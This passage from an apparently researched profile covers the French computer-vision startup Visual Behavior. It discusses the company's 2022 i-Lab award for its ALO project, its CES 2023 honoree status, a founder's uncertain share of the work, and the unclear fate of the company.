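Visual Behavior's main award came from i-Lab, a contest that the French state has run since 1999 to support new technology companies. The ministry's list shows the project, ALO, as a 2022 winner, with Agier as its leader. The jury chose 78 winners from 396 eligible applications and gave ten of them a grand prize, but ALO was not one of the ten. The prizes were handed out on 4 July 2022, according to Réseau SATT's *Concours d'innovation 2022* (2022). PULSALYS's *Concours d'innovation de l'Etat 2022* (2022), a press release from the Lyon incubator that supported the company, confirms the win.

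ALO's grant could have been as much as €600,000, the contest's maximum, but the ministry does not publish individual amounts. No report of a private investment round has turned up, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because small companies often raise money without announcing it.

Aloception was then an honoree in embedded technologies at the CES 2023 Innovation Awards. CES honoured the software itself. ActuIA links the award to the development kit, but the kit came out eight months after the fair, which took place in January 2023. Neither the CES nor the i-Lab award page reports a test of the software. The i-Lab win still means that a national jury found the project more convincing than most of its competitors.

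### Neveu's share and the company's fate

Neveu's work at Visual Behavior is hard to separate from that of his colleagues. ActuIA credits him with a "central role", which would be normal for a technical chief, but only Agier appears on the ministry's list and the README lists no authors. The README's example for Deformable DETR loads a photograph from the desktop of a user called "thibault", so Neveu may well have written or tested it, though Thibault is a common French name. The repository's commit history on GitHub, which records who made each change, would be much better evidence.

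The company's fate is also uncertain. An undated entry in the business directory Motherbase marks its website as disabled or its domain as for sale. The entry is for the right company, because Agier's email address in the ministry's list used the same domain. But a company can lose its domain because it has closed, changed its name, been bought or forgotten to renew. If Visual Behavior went into liquidation, there should be a notice in Bodacc, the French state's bulletin of commercial announcements. No such notice has been found, and the last dated sign of activity from the company itself is the launch of the kit in September 2023.
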